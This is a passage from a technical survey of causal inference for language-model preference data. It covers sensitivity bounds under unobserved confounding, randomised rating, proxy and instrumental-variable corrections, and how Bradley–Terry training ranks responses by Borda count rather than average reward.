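Kallus and Zhou trained policies on 48,458 women from the observational study and tested them on 13,594 from the trial. The baseline was to treat nobody. The outcome was systolic blood pressure, rather than heart disease, minus an invented bonus for each treated woman that represented the therapy's other benefits. They varied the bonus from 0.5 to 1.5 to test the method when treatment is mostly harmful, mostly helpful, or good for some women and bad for others.

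The table gives part of their results as gains over treating nobody, so a negative number means that the policy did harm.

| Bonus for treatment | Γ ≈ 1.05 | Γ ≈ 1.13 | Γ ≈ 1.20 | Γ ≈ 1.28 | Γ ≈ 7.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | −0.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.93 | −0.24 | −0.08 | 0.47 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1.43 | 0.18 | 0.22 | −0.21 | −0.51 | 0.00 |

In the first row, the method prevented harm. A policy that allowed for almost no confounding treated women who would have been better off without hormones, but with a slightly larger Γ the method returned to the baseline. In the second row, a moderate Γ turned a loss into a gain. The policies that did well in such intermediate cases tended to treat younger women, which agrees with clinical evidence that the therapy's risks outweigh its benefits in older women.

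The third row weakens the study's support for the method. Treatment helped most women in this case, and policies that nearly ignored confounding did well. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that falling back on the baseline is the worse strategy here. But in their results, robust policies at Γ ≈ 1.20 and 1.28 also did worse than the baseline, which the guarantee is supposed to prevent. The real confounding may have exceeded these limits, or sampling error may have been large. The two groups of women also differed, since the trial enrolled few younger women.

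Only a narrow range of Γ values is beneficial, and someone without a trial would have to choose Γ in advance. Kallus and Zhou propose a calibration plot to help with this choice. They train a policy at each of several values of Γ, then calculate each policy's worst-case performance if the real confounding were weaker or stronger than assumed. In the hormone data, a policy trained at Γ = 1.05 could do considerable harm if the real strength were between 1.1 and 1.2. One trained at 1.14 remained safe up to about 1.2 and lost little benefit if confounding was weaker. The plot shows how much harm or lost benefit could result from a wrong choice of Γ, but the analyst still needs outside evidence about which values are plausible.

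### Sharper bounds without an inner search

Kallus and Zhou require the weights for each kind of answer to represent the population as a whole, but don't require this within each prompt. Dorn and Guo corrected this fault for estimates of a single average. It is more serious in policy learning, where the aim is to treat different cases differently.

Suppose the company's log also recorded the topic of each question, and each style appeared half the time on each topic.

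| | Programming questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all questions | 20% | 80% |
| Technical answers win | 95% | 73.75% |
| Plain answers win | 55% | 81.25% |

These figures still average to 78% and 76%. An obvious candidate policy answers programming questions technically and everything else plainly. With plain answers as the baseline and Γ = 2, Kallus and Zhou's method gives this policy a worst-case gain of −0.09 and rejects it.

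The weights behind that result are impossible because they imply that programming makes up 12% of all questions when the analyst looks at technical answers but 28% for plain ones. The correct share is 20% in both cases.

If the weights have to be right for each topic, technical answers to programming questions are worth at least 0.925 at Γ = 2, and plain ones at most 0.6625. The new policy therefore gains at least 0.26 on a fifth of the questions, or about 0.05 overall. Its worst-case gain stays positive up to Γ = 9 with these sharp bounds, but only up to about Γ = 1.38 with the looser ones. The value 9 is the ratio of the two loss rates on programming questions (45% and 5%).

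Hess and colleagues train policies on averages of the sharp bounds for each response. Those bounds don't depend on the policy, so the program can compute them once. Training is then an ordinary optimisation problem that doesn't alternate between finding worst-case weights and adjusting the policy. Hess and colleagues argue that the alternating search is unstable because it relies on inverse-propensity weights, which can be very large.

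Their estimator of the bound is also efficient, meaning that no unbiased estimator has smaller variance in large samples. It allows any finite number of treatments, and they extend it to gains over a baseline. In experiments on synthetic and real data, it outperformed existing methods and a simple version that plugs estimated quantities directly into the formula.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, derive similar formulas and study two goals, maximising the worst-case value and maximising the worst-case gain over a baseline. They estimate both with doubly robust scores, in which small errors in the fitted models largely cancel out. The older method's guarantee holds only if the errors in the estimated propensities shrink as fast as 1/√n, which usually means the analyst must know the right formula for the propensities. The new method still works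 when these errors shrink more slowly, so analysts can use flexible tools such as random forests. A company that recorded its nominal propensities would not need this advantage.

They compared the methods in 100 simulated datasets of 2,000 people, with confounding of strength 4.5. A policy that ignored confounding treated 95% of people. As the assumed Γ increased, Kallus and Zhou's method abruptly stopped treating people, while the method that maximised the sharp worst-case gain stopped gradually. The latter produced the best average outcomes at about Γ = 2.7, well below the true strength. This is possible because the simulated confounder was not the worst the model allows. When the assumed Γ exceeded the true strength, maximising the worst-case value gave better outcomes than maximising the worst-case gain.

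Ishikawa, He and Kanamori obtain sharp bounds with a different method. They write the search for the worst-case weights as a convex optimisation problem, in which any local optimum is also a global one, and then convert it into one similar to fitting a regression. Their framework can also train policies.

Language models can give many different responses, so it matters whether the bound is sharp for more than two treatments. Hess and colleagues state that their bound is sharp for any finite number. Jin and colleagues prove sharpness for two treatments but regard it as an open question for more, because a single confounder might not be able to produce the worst case for every treatment at once. The problem arises only if a policy mixes several responses to the same prompt, since otherwise only one response's worst case matters. The bound is valid either way, but it might be lower than necessary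 for a mixture.

### Are worst-case policies too timid?

Choosing the policy with the best worst case often means doing almost nothing, even with sharp bounds. Jin and colleagues applied their methods to 9,223 applicants in a large American study of job training for disadvantaged adults. The study offered training at random, but about 23% of people did not follow their assignment, so those who took part may have been more motivated than those who did not. Assuming no confounding led to a policy of training almost everyone, while maximising the worst-case gain over training nobody led to almost no training once Γ reached 1.5.

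The other goal, maximising the worst-case value, gave a less cautious policy at Γ = 2, recommending training for people with at least 10.5 years of education and previous earnings below $35,144. But at Γ = 2.5 and above, it recommended training for only about 4.6% of applicants. Jin and colleagues used the random offers to judge how large Γ should be, and arrived at 2.5 for the first goal and 4.5 for the second. At those values, neither method gives much guidance on whom to train.

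A more cautious policy can treat more people. In data on 3,826 American children, a policy learned under the assumption of no confounding assigned none of them to Head Start, a public preschool programme for low-income families. At Γ = 3.6, the policy with the highest worst-case value assigned about 8%, mostly children from poorer families whose mothers had low test scores. Jin and colleagues welcome this as closer to the programme's purpose, but they have no trial data to check whether the children would do better.

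One way to answer the criticism that this approach is too cautious is to limit the average strength of the confounding as well as the maximum. Kallus and Zhou do this with a budgeted uncertainty set, which caps the average distance between the true and nominal weights. They suggest setting the cap at a fraction ρ of the largest average distance that Γ allows, and they use ρ = 0.5 and 0.25 in their simulations.

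In the running example at Γ = 2, a budget with ρ = 0.25 reduces the worst-case loss from switching to technical answers from 0.22 to 0.12. With this budget, the method recommends the switch up to about Γ = 1.11, compared with 1.06 without a budget. Since the switch is a mistake, recommending it over a wider range of Γ is slightly worse here. The budget is also an assumption that can be wrong. For technical answers, the router's true weights of 1.25 and 5 differ from the nominal weight of 2 by 1.2 on average, which is 40% of the maximum at Γ = 4. A budget with ρ = 0.25 would therefore exclude the true weights, though ρ = 0.5 would include them.

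A second objection is that the baseline decides the outcome whenever the data are ambiguous. Jin and colleagues show that if policies can treat every prompt differently, the one with the best worst-case gain switches to a response only where the whole range for the difference favours it. Where the range includes zero, it keeps the baseline's behaviour. Kallus and Zhou consider this appropriate in medicine, where the standard of care rests on earlier evidence and a new drug may have side effects. Keeping the baseline is harder to defend if it is the answer style a company happened to launch with.

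Dropping the baseline and maximising the worst-case value doesn't solve the problem, because it compares the policies' worst cases even though different confounders may produce them. It can also replace a good baseline without evidence that the new policy is better. Another option is minimax regret, measured against the better of the two styles, which again gives a mixture when the ranking is uncertain. If the value of technical answers minus that of plain ones lies between −a and b, the share of technical answers under minimax regret is b/(a + b). The table applies these rules to the company's original log, using the sharp bounds.

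| Rule | Γ = 1 | Γ = 2 | Γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case value | Technical | Technical | Technical |
| Best worst-case gain over plain answers | Technical | Plain | Plain |
| Best worst-case gain over technical answers | Technical | Technical | Technical |
| Minimax regret against the better style | Technical | 57% technical, 43% plain | 52% technical, 48% plain |

Even at Γ = 4, which correctly describes the router, the rules recommend three different policies. Their true values are 0.60 for technical answers, 0.70 for plain ones and about 0.65 for the mixture. Knowing the strength of the confounding would not be enough to choose a policy, because the rules differ in which mistakes they penalize most.

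The company may have a better option than either style. Jin and colleagues consider letting people keep choosing their own treatment, as they did when the data were collected. This option's value is the average outcome in the log, so confounding adds no uncertainty to it. In the job-training study, the policy with the best worst-case value at Γ = 1.5 let 98.5% of applicants choose for themselves.

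For the company, the equivalent is to leave the router in place. The router's answers won 77% of the time, and above Γ = 1.09 neither style has a worst-case value that high. A cautious company would therefore keep the router, whose value of 0.77 is in fact higher than the true value of either uniform style. The confounding that made the two styles hard to compare came from the router, which was matching people to answers fairly well. Keeping the router doesn't help if the company has to replace it or wants to evaluate a model whose answers never passed through it.

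## The case for recording, randomising or finding proxies for the confounder

Bounds computed at the router's true strength of confounding did not show which style of answer was better. But about 700 new judgments, with a coin toss deciding which style each rater saw, would have given the company an 80% chance of a statistically significant result in favour of plain answers. On this view, a missing confounder is a fault in data collection, and developers should work on repairing it rather than on calculating how much damage it could do.

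Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, argue that developers should check whether a log contains enough information to determine a decision's effect before choosing how to estimate it. They also recommend research on sensitivity analysis and partial identification for preference data that violate the usual assumptions, so they treat repair and bounding as compatible. Each repair rests on its own assumption, and most need information that a typical preference dataset lacks.

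### The HH-RLHF experiment

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF to show how confounding affects a reward model. Their confounder, C, is the rater's objective, either helpfulness or harmlessness. There are also two types of prompt, one suited to each objective. A parameter ρ sets how closely the objective and prompt type align. They are unrelated at ρ = 0.5 and always match at ρ = 1.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar compared three reward models as ρ rose from 0.5 to 1. The base model had no special protection against confounding. The multihead model had a separate output for each objective. The adversarial model also had a training penalty that discouraged it from representing the text in a way that revealed the objective. The hardest test used inconsistent examples, where the objective did not match the type of prompt. At ρ = 1, accuracy on these examples was just below 55%, where guessing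 would give 50%. They conclude that causally motivated designs can make reward models more robust.

At ρ = 1 the training data contain no inconsistent examples, so there is no overlap and a model can only extrapolate from the consistent ones. Better training methods can help when the data include a few inconsistent examples, but they can't make up for having none.

The experiment also depends on knowing C. The multihead model needs each rater's objective to choose an output, and the adversarial penalty needs it to check what the text representation reveals. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge this limitation. Their methods would not help the company in the running example, which never recorded who was an expert.

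### Randomising what raters see

Randomisation works even if nobody can name the confounder, because a coin toss is unrelated to every trait of the rater. For example, the company could collect 1,000 new judgments and toss a coin to choose the style of each answer.

| | Experts | Lay raters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical answers | 225 wins out of 250 | 75 wins out of 250 | 300 out of 500 |
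| Plain answers | 150 wins out of 250 | 200 wins out of 250 | 350 out of 500 |

The analyst sees only the last column, which gives the correct values of 0.60 for technical answers and 0.70 for plain ones. The 95% interval for the advantage of plain answers is about 0.04 to 0.16. Even a million judgments from the original router would still have favoured technical answers.

Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, applied this idea to training. When readers choose their own texts, people who use hate speech are more likely both to read hateful posts and to rate them highly, so a model trained on the ratings may learn to favour such posts. Crowdsourcing platforms often assign texts at random, which removes the link between readers' traits and the texts they read. Lin and colleagues trained a language model to maximise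 the inverse-propensity estimate of its value on these randomised data. The estimate is unbiased if the assignment probabilities are known and every text the model might write had some chance of being assigned. In their experiments the method outperformed the baselines.

Loghmani's *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) measured how much worse a model predicts when it is trained without randomised data. The news site Upworthy had tested alternative headlines on random groups of visitors. Loghmani trained one model on these comparisons and another on a single headline from each test, as if the site had never run experiments. Both models then predicted the winners of tests they had not seen. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, the first model scored 0.82 and the second 0.74. Confounding explains only part of the gap, because the second model also had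 about a quarter as many headlines and no side-by-side comparisons.

Loghmani also found that confounding can mislead developers when they tune a model. Both models used a penalty against overly complex fits. For the model without experiments, tuning on held-out data of the same kind gave a penalty strength of 18,000, but 50,000 did best on the randomised tests. Click rates varied from month to month, and the training and held-out headlines shared that pattern, so learning it made a model look better than it was.

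Randomisation would give some users answers they like less. The router's answers won 77% of the time, and choosing between the styles by coin toss would win 65% of the time, so 1,000 randomised judgments would mean about 120 fewer wins. The company could avoid most of this loss by following the router for nine users in ten and tossing a coin for the tenth. It could avoid the loss entirely by storing the router's own probabilities, since the router already made some of its choices at random.

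Randomisation gives valid results only for the people who take part. A laboratory that runs the experiment with paid annotators learns what they think of answers to questions they may never have wanted to ask. Assigning prompts as well as responses at random removes the link between raters' traits and their prompts, which helps a reward model separate the effect of a question from the effect of the people who ask it. But annotators who do not need an answer may judge it by different standards from users who do. Randomising answers for real users avoids that problem, though selective voting can bring the bias back.

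### Recording the rater and the setting

If the company had recorded professions, it could have corrected its existing log. Weighting each group's win rate by the group's share of all raters gives the true value of 0.60 for technical answers.

Sometimes a less revealing record is enough. Suppose the log gave each rater an arbitrary code and contained 20 judgments per rater. An expert would see more than ten technical answers 99.7% of the time, and a lay rater only about once in 2,000 cases. An analyst could therefore sort raters almost perfectly by how the router had treated them, without knowing their occupations. This works only if each rater's tastes and the way the router treats them stay the same. A code would not capture fatigue late in a session, so the log would also need the time and order of the tasks.

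Even a small error rate in the records can leave much of the bias in place. Suppose raters stated their own profession and 10% of each group gave the wrong one. Adjusting for stated profession would give estimates of 0.68 for technical answers and 0.73 for plain ones, which puts the two styles in the right order but leaves nearly half of the bias in the technical estimate. This bias remains because some of the raters recorded as lay are experts, and the router sent technical answers to those experts far more often than to the actual lay raters.

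Privacy concerns make errors in recorded confounders hard to avoid. Users may not want to reveal an illness or a job, and may give a false answer if asked. Even an arbitrary code links a person's prompts, and a long enough series may identify its author. A platform that publishes coarse categories instead of exact ones protects its users better but leaves more confounding within each category.

Another possibility is to ask raters for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* uses short written explanations when training agents from preferences. Its method, ReCouPLe, steers the reward model towards features that match the stated reason and away from those that only occurred alongside the preferred behaviour. A reason could help show that a rater liked an answer's precision and not its length. However, it can't replace a record of the rater's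 profession, because raters give reasons after seeing a response. The reasons therefore depend partly on what the router showed them, and adjusting for reasons as if they were background traits could add bias.

### Adjusting for recorded confounders

Even a small amount of confounding can grow during training. Loghmani used questions and answers from a forum about academic life, where answers posted on Mondays tend to score higher, probably because more people visit early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer after the votes were in, so the phrase could not have influenced them. Among pairs with exactly one Monday answer, that answer had the higher score only 52% of the time.

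A model trained to imitate the answers used the word "Happy" in 13.7% of its own answers. After direct preference optimisation on the scores, it used the word in 21.2%, because the training had rewarded the word even though nobody had voted for it.

Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, try to prevent this when the dataset records the confounder. For HH-RLHF, they use the worker's task, helpfulness or harmlessness. For SHP, a dataset of Reddit posts and replies, they use the community where the post appeared. They start from the standard adjustment formula, where L is the label and u the confounder:

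P(L | do(x, y, y′)) = Σ_u P(L | x, y, y′, u) · P(u)

The "do" means that the prompt and responses are set from outside instead of arising as they did in the data. This calculation gave the 0.60 from the recorded professions. It assumes that u includes every confounder that matters.

The table shows how often each trained model's implied reward was higher for the response that people had preferred, and how often another language model, used as a judge, rated the trained model's output above that response.

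| Model and dataset | Accuracy, ordinary method | Accuracy, adjusted method | Win rate, ordinary method | Win rate, adjusted method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, HH-RLHF | 57.4% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 56.8% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, HH-RLHF | 58.2% | 60.2% | 54.7% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HH-RLHF | 60.2% | 62.9% | 58.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, SHP | 58.6% | 64.5% | 52.7% | 54.5% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, SHP | 60.5% | 63.7% | 52.8% | 55.0% |
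| Qwen2.5-3B, SHP | 58.6% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 55.5% |

The adjusted method did better in every comparison except one win rate, but these results are weak evidence that it removed confounding. The accuracy test uses held-out labels from the same source, which share the confounding of the training labels. The choice of the preferred response in the win-rate test shares it too. An analyst who corrected the company's log perfectly would predict the rest of that log worse than one who learned its biased win rates. The accuracies are all multiples of 1/256, which suggests that the test set has 256 pairs and that the largest gain comes from 15 of them.

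A more basic problem is that the training algorithm does not seem to carry out the formula, which is itself sound. The formula requires a separate win rate for each value of u, estimated from the records with that value. The algorithm instead attaches several sampled values of u to each comparison and keeps the original label for all of them. In the running example, an expert's verdict would also count as a lay rater's. Both groups would then appear to prefer technical answers 78% of the time, and averaging over the groups would give 0.78 again. The gains therefore probably have some other cause.

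Loghmani's own correction, DeconfoundLM, estimates how much the confounder added to each outcome, subtracts that amount, and trains on what remains. Loghmani tested it on simulated scores for sports headlines, where the true effect is known. Each score was the headline's sentiment (how positive it sounds) plus a tenth of the team's popularity and some noise. In the harder version, popularity included a term equal to −10.5 times the sentiment. For each extra unit of sentiment, a headline therefore gained 1 point from sentiment and lost 1.05 from popularity, which made positive headlines look slightly harmful.

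| What the model learned from | Average sentiment of its headlines |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.493 |
| Raw score, with popularity added to the text | 0.494 |
| Raw score, with popularity as a numerical input | 0.521 |
| Score corrected by DeconfoundLM | 0.850 |
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.881 |

DeconfoundLM recovered nearly all of the effect, while giving the reward model the confounder as an extra input hardly helped. The correction requires that popularity was recorded and that it had the same effect on every headline. A confounder in rater data may not have such a uniform effect. In the running example, expertise raises the win rate of technical answers by 60 points and lowers that of plain ones by 20, so no single amount would describe its effect. The correction also assumes that the headline did not affect popularity. If a gloomy headline had itself drawn the extra readers, their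 clicks would have been part of the headline's effect and should not have been subtracted.

### Modelling who gives feedback

Many users never rate an answer, and those who do may have unusual tastes. In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues set out to train reward models on feedback from ordinary users instead of paid annotators. In *ImplicitRM*, Wang, Yang and colleagues, an overlapping group, do so using behaviour such as clicking on or copying an answer. A copied answer was probably useful, but a user who doesn't copy an answer hasn't necessarily rejected it, so these data lack clear negative examples.

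Corrections for selective feedback give more weight to the kinds of user who seldom respond. In the coin-toss example, experts voted on 80% of technical answers and lay raters on 20%. Technical answers got 180 wins from experts and 15 from lay raters. Dividing each count by that group's voting rate gives (180/0.8 + 15/0.2)/500 = 0.60, the true value.

The correction again requires knowing who was an expert. If the log records only the answer, the correction leaves the estimate at 0.78, because both styles received votes at the same rate. A flexible model of who votes can correct for any pattern that depends on recorded information, such as the topic or the length of the answer, but not for tastes that the log doesn't record.

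### Proxy variables

A proxy is a recorded variable that is related to the hidden trait but doesn't measure it exactly. Treating a proxy as the trait itself removes only some of the bias, as the errors in stated professions showed. But two proxies can remove all of it if they have the right properties, which *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) sets out for decisions made over time. One proxy must depend on the hidden trait but not on the action. The other must carry information about the trait but have no separate influence on the outcome or on the first proxy.

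Suppose the company has two proxies for expertise. One is a short quiz, given to every rater, that 80% of experts and 20% of lay raters pass. The other is the style of the previous answer the rater saw, which is already in the log. The router chose each answer separately, so a rater whose previous answer was technical is more likely to be an expert. The table divides the 500 raters who now see a technical answer by the style of their previous one.

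| Previous answer | Raters | Passed the quiz | Prefer the technical answer to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 340 | 76.5% | 86.5% |
| Plain | 160 | 50% | 60% |

The pass rate and the win rate both differ by 26.5 points between the two groups because the groups have different shares of experts. The two rates are therefore linearly related, with the win rate always 10 points above the pass rate. Since 50% of all raters pass the quiz, the value of technical answers is 0.60. The same calculation gives 0.70 for plain answers. Treating the quiz as a perfect record of expertise would have given 0.73 for technical answers.

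(The second group already has the same pass rate as the whole population, which is a coincidence of the symmetrical routing. In general, the analyst would have to extend the line beyond both groups.)

The method doesn't use anyone's profession or the accuracy of the quiz, but it depends on three assumptions. The quiz must not affect which answers raters see, except through expertise. The previous answer must not change how a rater judges the next one. This could easily fail if raters compare each answer with the last. The proxies must vary enough to distinguish every relevant type of rater, a condition Li and colleagues call completeness. Two groups of raters are enough when there are two types, but ten types would require at least ten distinguishable groups and ten kinds of quiz result. If the groups differ only slightly, small errors in the rates produce large errors in the estimate.

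Researchers have mostly used proxies in other fields. Li and colleagues studied a German survey of families, where the action was time spent with family, and suggest housing, work and education as sources of proxies. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses proxies to recover expected rewards when a dataset omits the context in which an expert acted. This requires certain probability matrices to be invertible, which is the counterpart of completeness when there are finitely many types. Nobody appears to have tried the proxy method on human comparisons of language-model responses, although a platform with repeated judgments and a pre-task quiz would have the necessary data.

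### Instruments

An instrument is something that changes which response a rater sees, is unrelated to the rater's traits, and affects the judgment only through the response. Preference data contain several candidates. An annotation platform might use different models on different days and give each task to whichever worker is free. A busy server might send some requests to a smaller model. Either might come close to random assignment, though neither is a deliberate experiment.

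Each candidate could fail for a different reason. Workers who log on at night may have different tastes from those who log on in the morning. A busy server may delay answers, which could affect votes directly. In HH-RLHF, the weekly replacement of models is a poor candidate because the pool of workers changed over the same period.

Even a valid instrument may not give the policy value. In the company's second week, for example, the router sent technical answers to all the experts and 60% of the lay raters. If the raters were otherwise alike in both weeks, the week is an instrument.

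| | Technical answers shown | Total wins |
|---|---|---|
| First week | 500 out of 1,000 | 770 |
| Second week | 800 out of 1,000 | 700 |

Showing 300 more technical answers led to 70 fewer wins, so each one reduced wins by 0.23 on average. The true average difference between the styles is 0.10. The estimate applies only to the raters whose answers changed, and two thirds of them were lay people, who dislike technical answers. Its direction is correct, but it overstates the advantage of plain answers for the whole population. To recover 0.10, the analyst would need a further assumption, such as that the raters who switched had the same average preference between the styles as everyone else.

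Some work on language models already uses instrumental variables. Frauen and colleagues cite a framework by Xia and others that uses them to remove confounding during alignment. DeconfoundLM used one to estimate the effect of popularity in the headline simulations, where Loghmani could make sure that the assumptions held.

### Combining a small randomised sample with a large log

Randomised judgments are expensive and confounded ones are plentiful, so it makes sense to use both. Lin and colleagues give a doubly robust estimator that does this. It fits a reward model ĝ to any data, including a confounded log, and then uses the randomised sample to correct the model's errors. For n randomised judgments, where p_i is the known probability of showing response y_i,

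V̂(π) = (average of ĝ over the policy's responses) + (1/n) · Σ_i [π(y_i | x_i) / p_i] · (W_i − ĝ(x_i, y_i))

ĝ, fitted to the company's log, predicts that technical answers win 78% of the time. Suppose the company then collects 100 judgments, choosing the answer type by coin toss, and 30 of the 50 technical answers win. ĝ predicted 39 wins. Each technical answer has a weight of 2, so the correction is 2 × (30 − 39)/100 = −0.18, and the estimate is 0.78 − 0.18 = 0.60. Lin and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however wrong ĝ is, as long as the randomisation probabilities are correct.

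In this small case the log added nothing, because 30 wins out of 50 already gives 0.60. The log is useful when it helps predict which answers do well. Suppose technical answers truly win 95% of the time on half the prompts and 25% on the other half. With 50 randomised judgments of technical answers, the standard error of a simple average is about 0.07. A reward model trained on the log might predict win rates of 75% and 5%. Both are 20 points too low, but the gap between them is right, so using the model reduces the standard error to about 0.05. A simple average would need about 100 judgments to be as precise.

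This gain requires generating enough responses from the language model to average ĝ accurately. It also shrinks if the log is misleading about which answers do better than others, and a badly confounded reward model can make the estimate less precise than one from the randomised sample alone. The estimate would still be unbiased, so the company would see a wider interval rather than a narrow one around the wrong value.

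Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, treat the combination as a sequence. A system first learns what it can from confounded records and then improves its policy through experiments of its own. A company could follow this order by using its log to choose which policies deserve a randomised test. (The same test could help it estimate a realistic value of Γ.)

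A company that can randomise could also show a new policy's responses to a random group of users and count the wins, without any weighting. A randomised log is more useful when there are many candidate policies, since each judgment can help evaluate all of them. It loses that advantage when a new policy produces responses unlike any in the sample, because the weights become extreme and the company has to collect new judgments.

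None of this helps with datasets that have already been collected. Researchers who download HH-RLHF can adjust for the worker's task and the batch, but they can't randomise workers who gave their verdicts years ago or ask them what they knew about the subject. The bounds have to allow for any confounding that remains after adjustment.

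## The case that average value is unidentified even without confounding

If each rater sees randomly chosen answers, a large enough log gives the correct win rate of every answer. A win rate measures the share of raters who prefer an answer, but not how strongly. Some researchers think a policy's value should be its average reward, which takes strength into account. Anonymous yes/no comparisons don't determine average reward even without confounding, because populations with very different average rewards can produce the same win rates.

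### One set of win rates, two rankings

Let r_i(y) be the reward that rater i assigns to response y, relative to the reference answer. If each rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, then

win rate of y = E_i[ σ(r_i(y)) ] and average reward of y = E_i[ r_i(y) ]

The two averages can disagree because σ flattens out. Raising a rater's reward from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the chance of a win, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds about one.

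Suppose technical answers in the running example win 99% of the time with experts and 20% of the time with lay raters, while plain answers win as often as before. Each rater's reward for an answer is the log-odds that it wins.

| | Experts | Lay raters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, win rate | 99% | 20% | 0.595 |
| Technical, reward | 4.60 | −1.39 | 1.60 |
| Plain, win rate | 60% | 80% | 0.70 |
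| Plain, reward | 0.41 | 1.39 | 0.90 |

Plain answers have the higher win rate, but technical answers have the higher average reward. (With the original figures of 90% and 30%, plain answers were better on both measures.)

We could learn only the win rates, 0.595 and 0.70, from a randomised log. If all raters were alike, these would imply rewards of 0.38 for technical answers and 0.85 for plain ones, which reverses the ranking. If technical answers instead won 99.99% of the time with experts and 19.01% with lay raters, their win rate would still be 0.595, but their average reward would be 3.88. The average could also be arbitrarily low with the same win rate, if 40% of raters almost never preferred technical answers and the rest almost always did. Manski's bounds are uninformative here because rewards have no upper or lower limit.

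Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when raters always pick the option they value more, every learning algorithm ranks some population's average rewards wrongly, even with unlimited comparisons. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend this to raters who choose with some randomness, including those who follow the Bradley–Terry model. The problem can arise with only two responses and two types of rater. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, attribute it to σ being nonlinear. If the chance of a win rose linearly with the reward, the average win rate would determine the average reward.

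Shirali and colleagues also argue that average reward is the right target for a single policy that serves everyone. Because comparisons determine only differences between rewards, adding 10 to all of an expert's rewards could change which group appears worst off without changing any choices. A rule that maximises the reward of the worst-off group would therefore depend on an arbitrary number. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards avoid this dependence. Equal weight for each person is the natural choice, though they accept that policymakers might give disadvantaged people more weight.

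### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects judgments but isn't an input to the reward model. It could be the rater's identity, the day of the week, the instructions the rater followed or a momentary lapse. An unrecorded confounder is one kind of hidden context, but hidden context doesn't have to affect which responses raters see.

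Their main example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to university. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority gains a little, while poorer students lose information they need to afford university. With invented numbers, if 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20% gain 10, showing it is worth 1.2 units on average but wins only 20% of comparisons.

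In such cases, standard training ranks responses by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting theorist, Jean-Charles de Borda. The Borda count of a response is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a response drawn at random from those used for comparison. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose that the reward model can give every response its own score and has unlimited data. At the best fit, each response y satisfies

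average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y beats z)

where z is the randomly drawn opponent. If the predicted win rate on the left were too low, raising r(y) would improve the fit. The right side is the Borda count. The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. Shirali and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation follows the same order, in the sense that it raises a response's probability relative to the reference policy most where the Borda count is highest.

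A response's Borda count depends on which responses it is compared with, so how developers choose comparisons can affect what the model learns. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of rater and three responses with average rewards of 4.5, 5 and 4. When the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses, and the other two are equally common, training favours the second response. At 4%, it favours the first. This happens even with unlimited data and full overlap.

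To see how often this might matter, they analysed 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, treating the answer options as responses and estimating rewards for groups with different political leanings. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. These counts depend on the model used to estimate rewards, and survey options may divide people more or less than chatbot responses do.

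The Borda count can also fail to rank first a response that beats every other one head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the failures that standard training inherits. In the modified example, under the Bradley–Terry model, experts would prefer a technical answer to a plain one 98.5% of the time and lay raters 5.9% of the time, or 52% on average, so technical answers beat plain answers as well as the reference. But if all three are equally common in the comparisons, technical answers win 56% of their comparisons with the other two and plain answers win 59%, so training favours plain answers.

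Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count and average reward give the same ranking if raters' deviations from the average reward are independent across responses and have the same well-behaved distribution for each. The running example breaks this condition, since rewards deviate from their average by about 3 for technical answers and 0.5 for plain ones. Specialised or controversial answers seem likely to break it too, because they divide people more than bland ones.

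Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for hidden context in the helpfulness and harmlessness data of HH-RLHF. They measured how often a reward model scored a harmful response to a jailbreak prompt (one designed to bypass a model's safeguards) above a safe response. The rate was 52% for a model trained on the helpfulness data, 4% for one trained on the harmlessness data, and 25% for one trained on both without labels to tell them apart. Their method learns a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single score. Ranking responses by the low end of that distribution cut the rate for the combined data to 13% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68% to 66%.

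The method is useful for flagging disagreement among raters, but it doesn't overturn the impossibility result. It requires assuming a form for the distribution and that a rater's rewards for two responses are independent.

### Distortion

Even if a developer can't identify the policy with the highest average reward, it may be possible to limit how much worse the chosen policy is. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, do this with distortion, a measure from voting theory. They assume that each rater i has a utility u_i(y) between 0 and 1 for every response, and prefers y to z with probability

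σ(β · (u_i(y) − u_i(z)))

They call β the Bradley–Terry temperature. A higher β makes raters more decisive. At β = 4.6, a rater whose utilities for two responses are 1 and 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. The distortion of a training method is then

the largest value, over all populations, of (highest attainable average utility) / (average utility of the learned policy)

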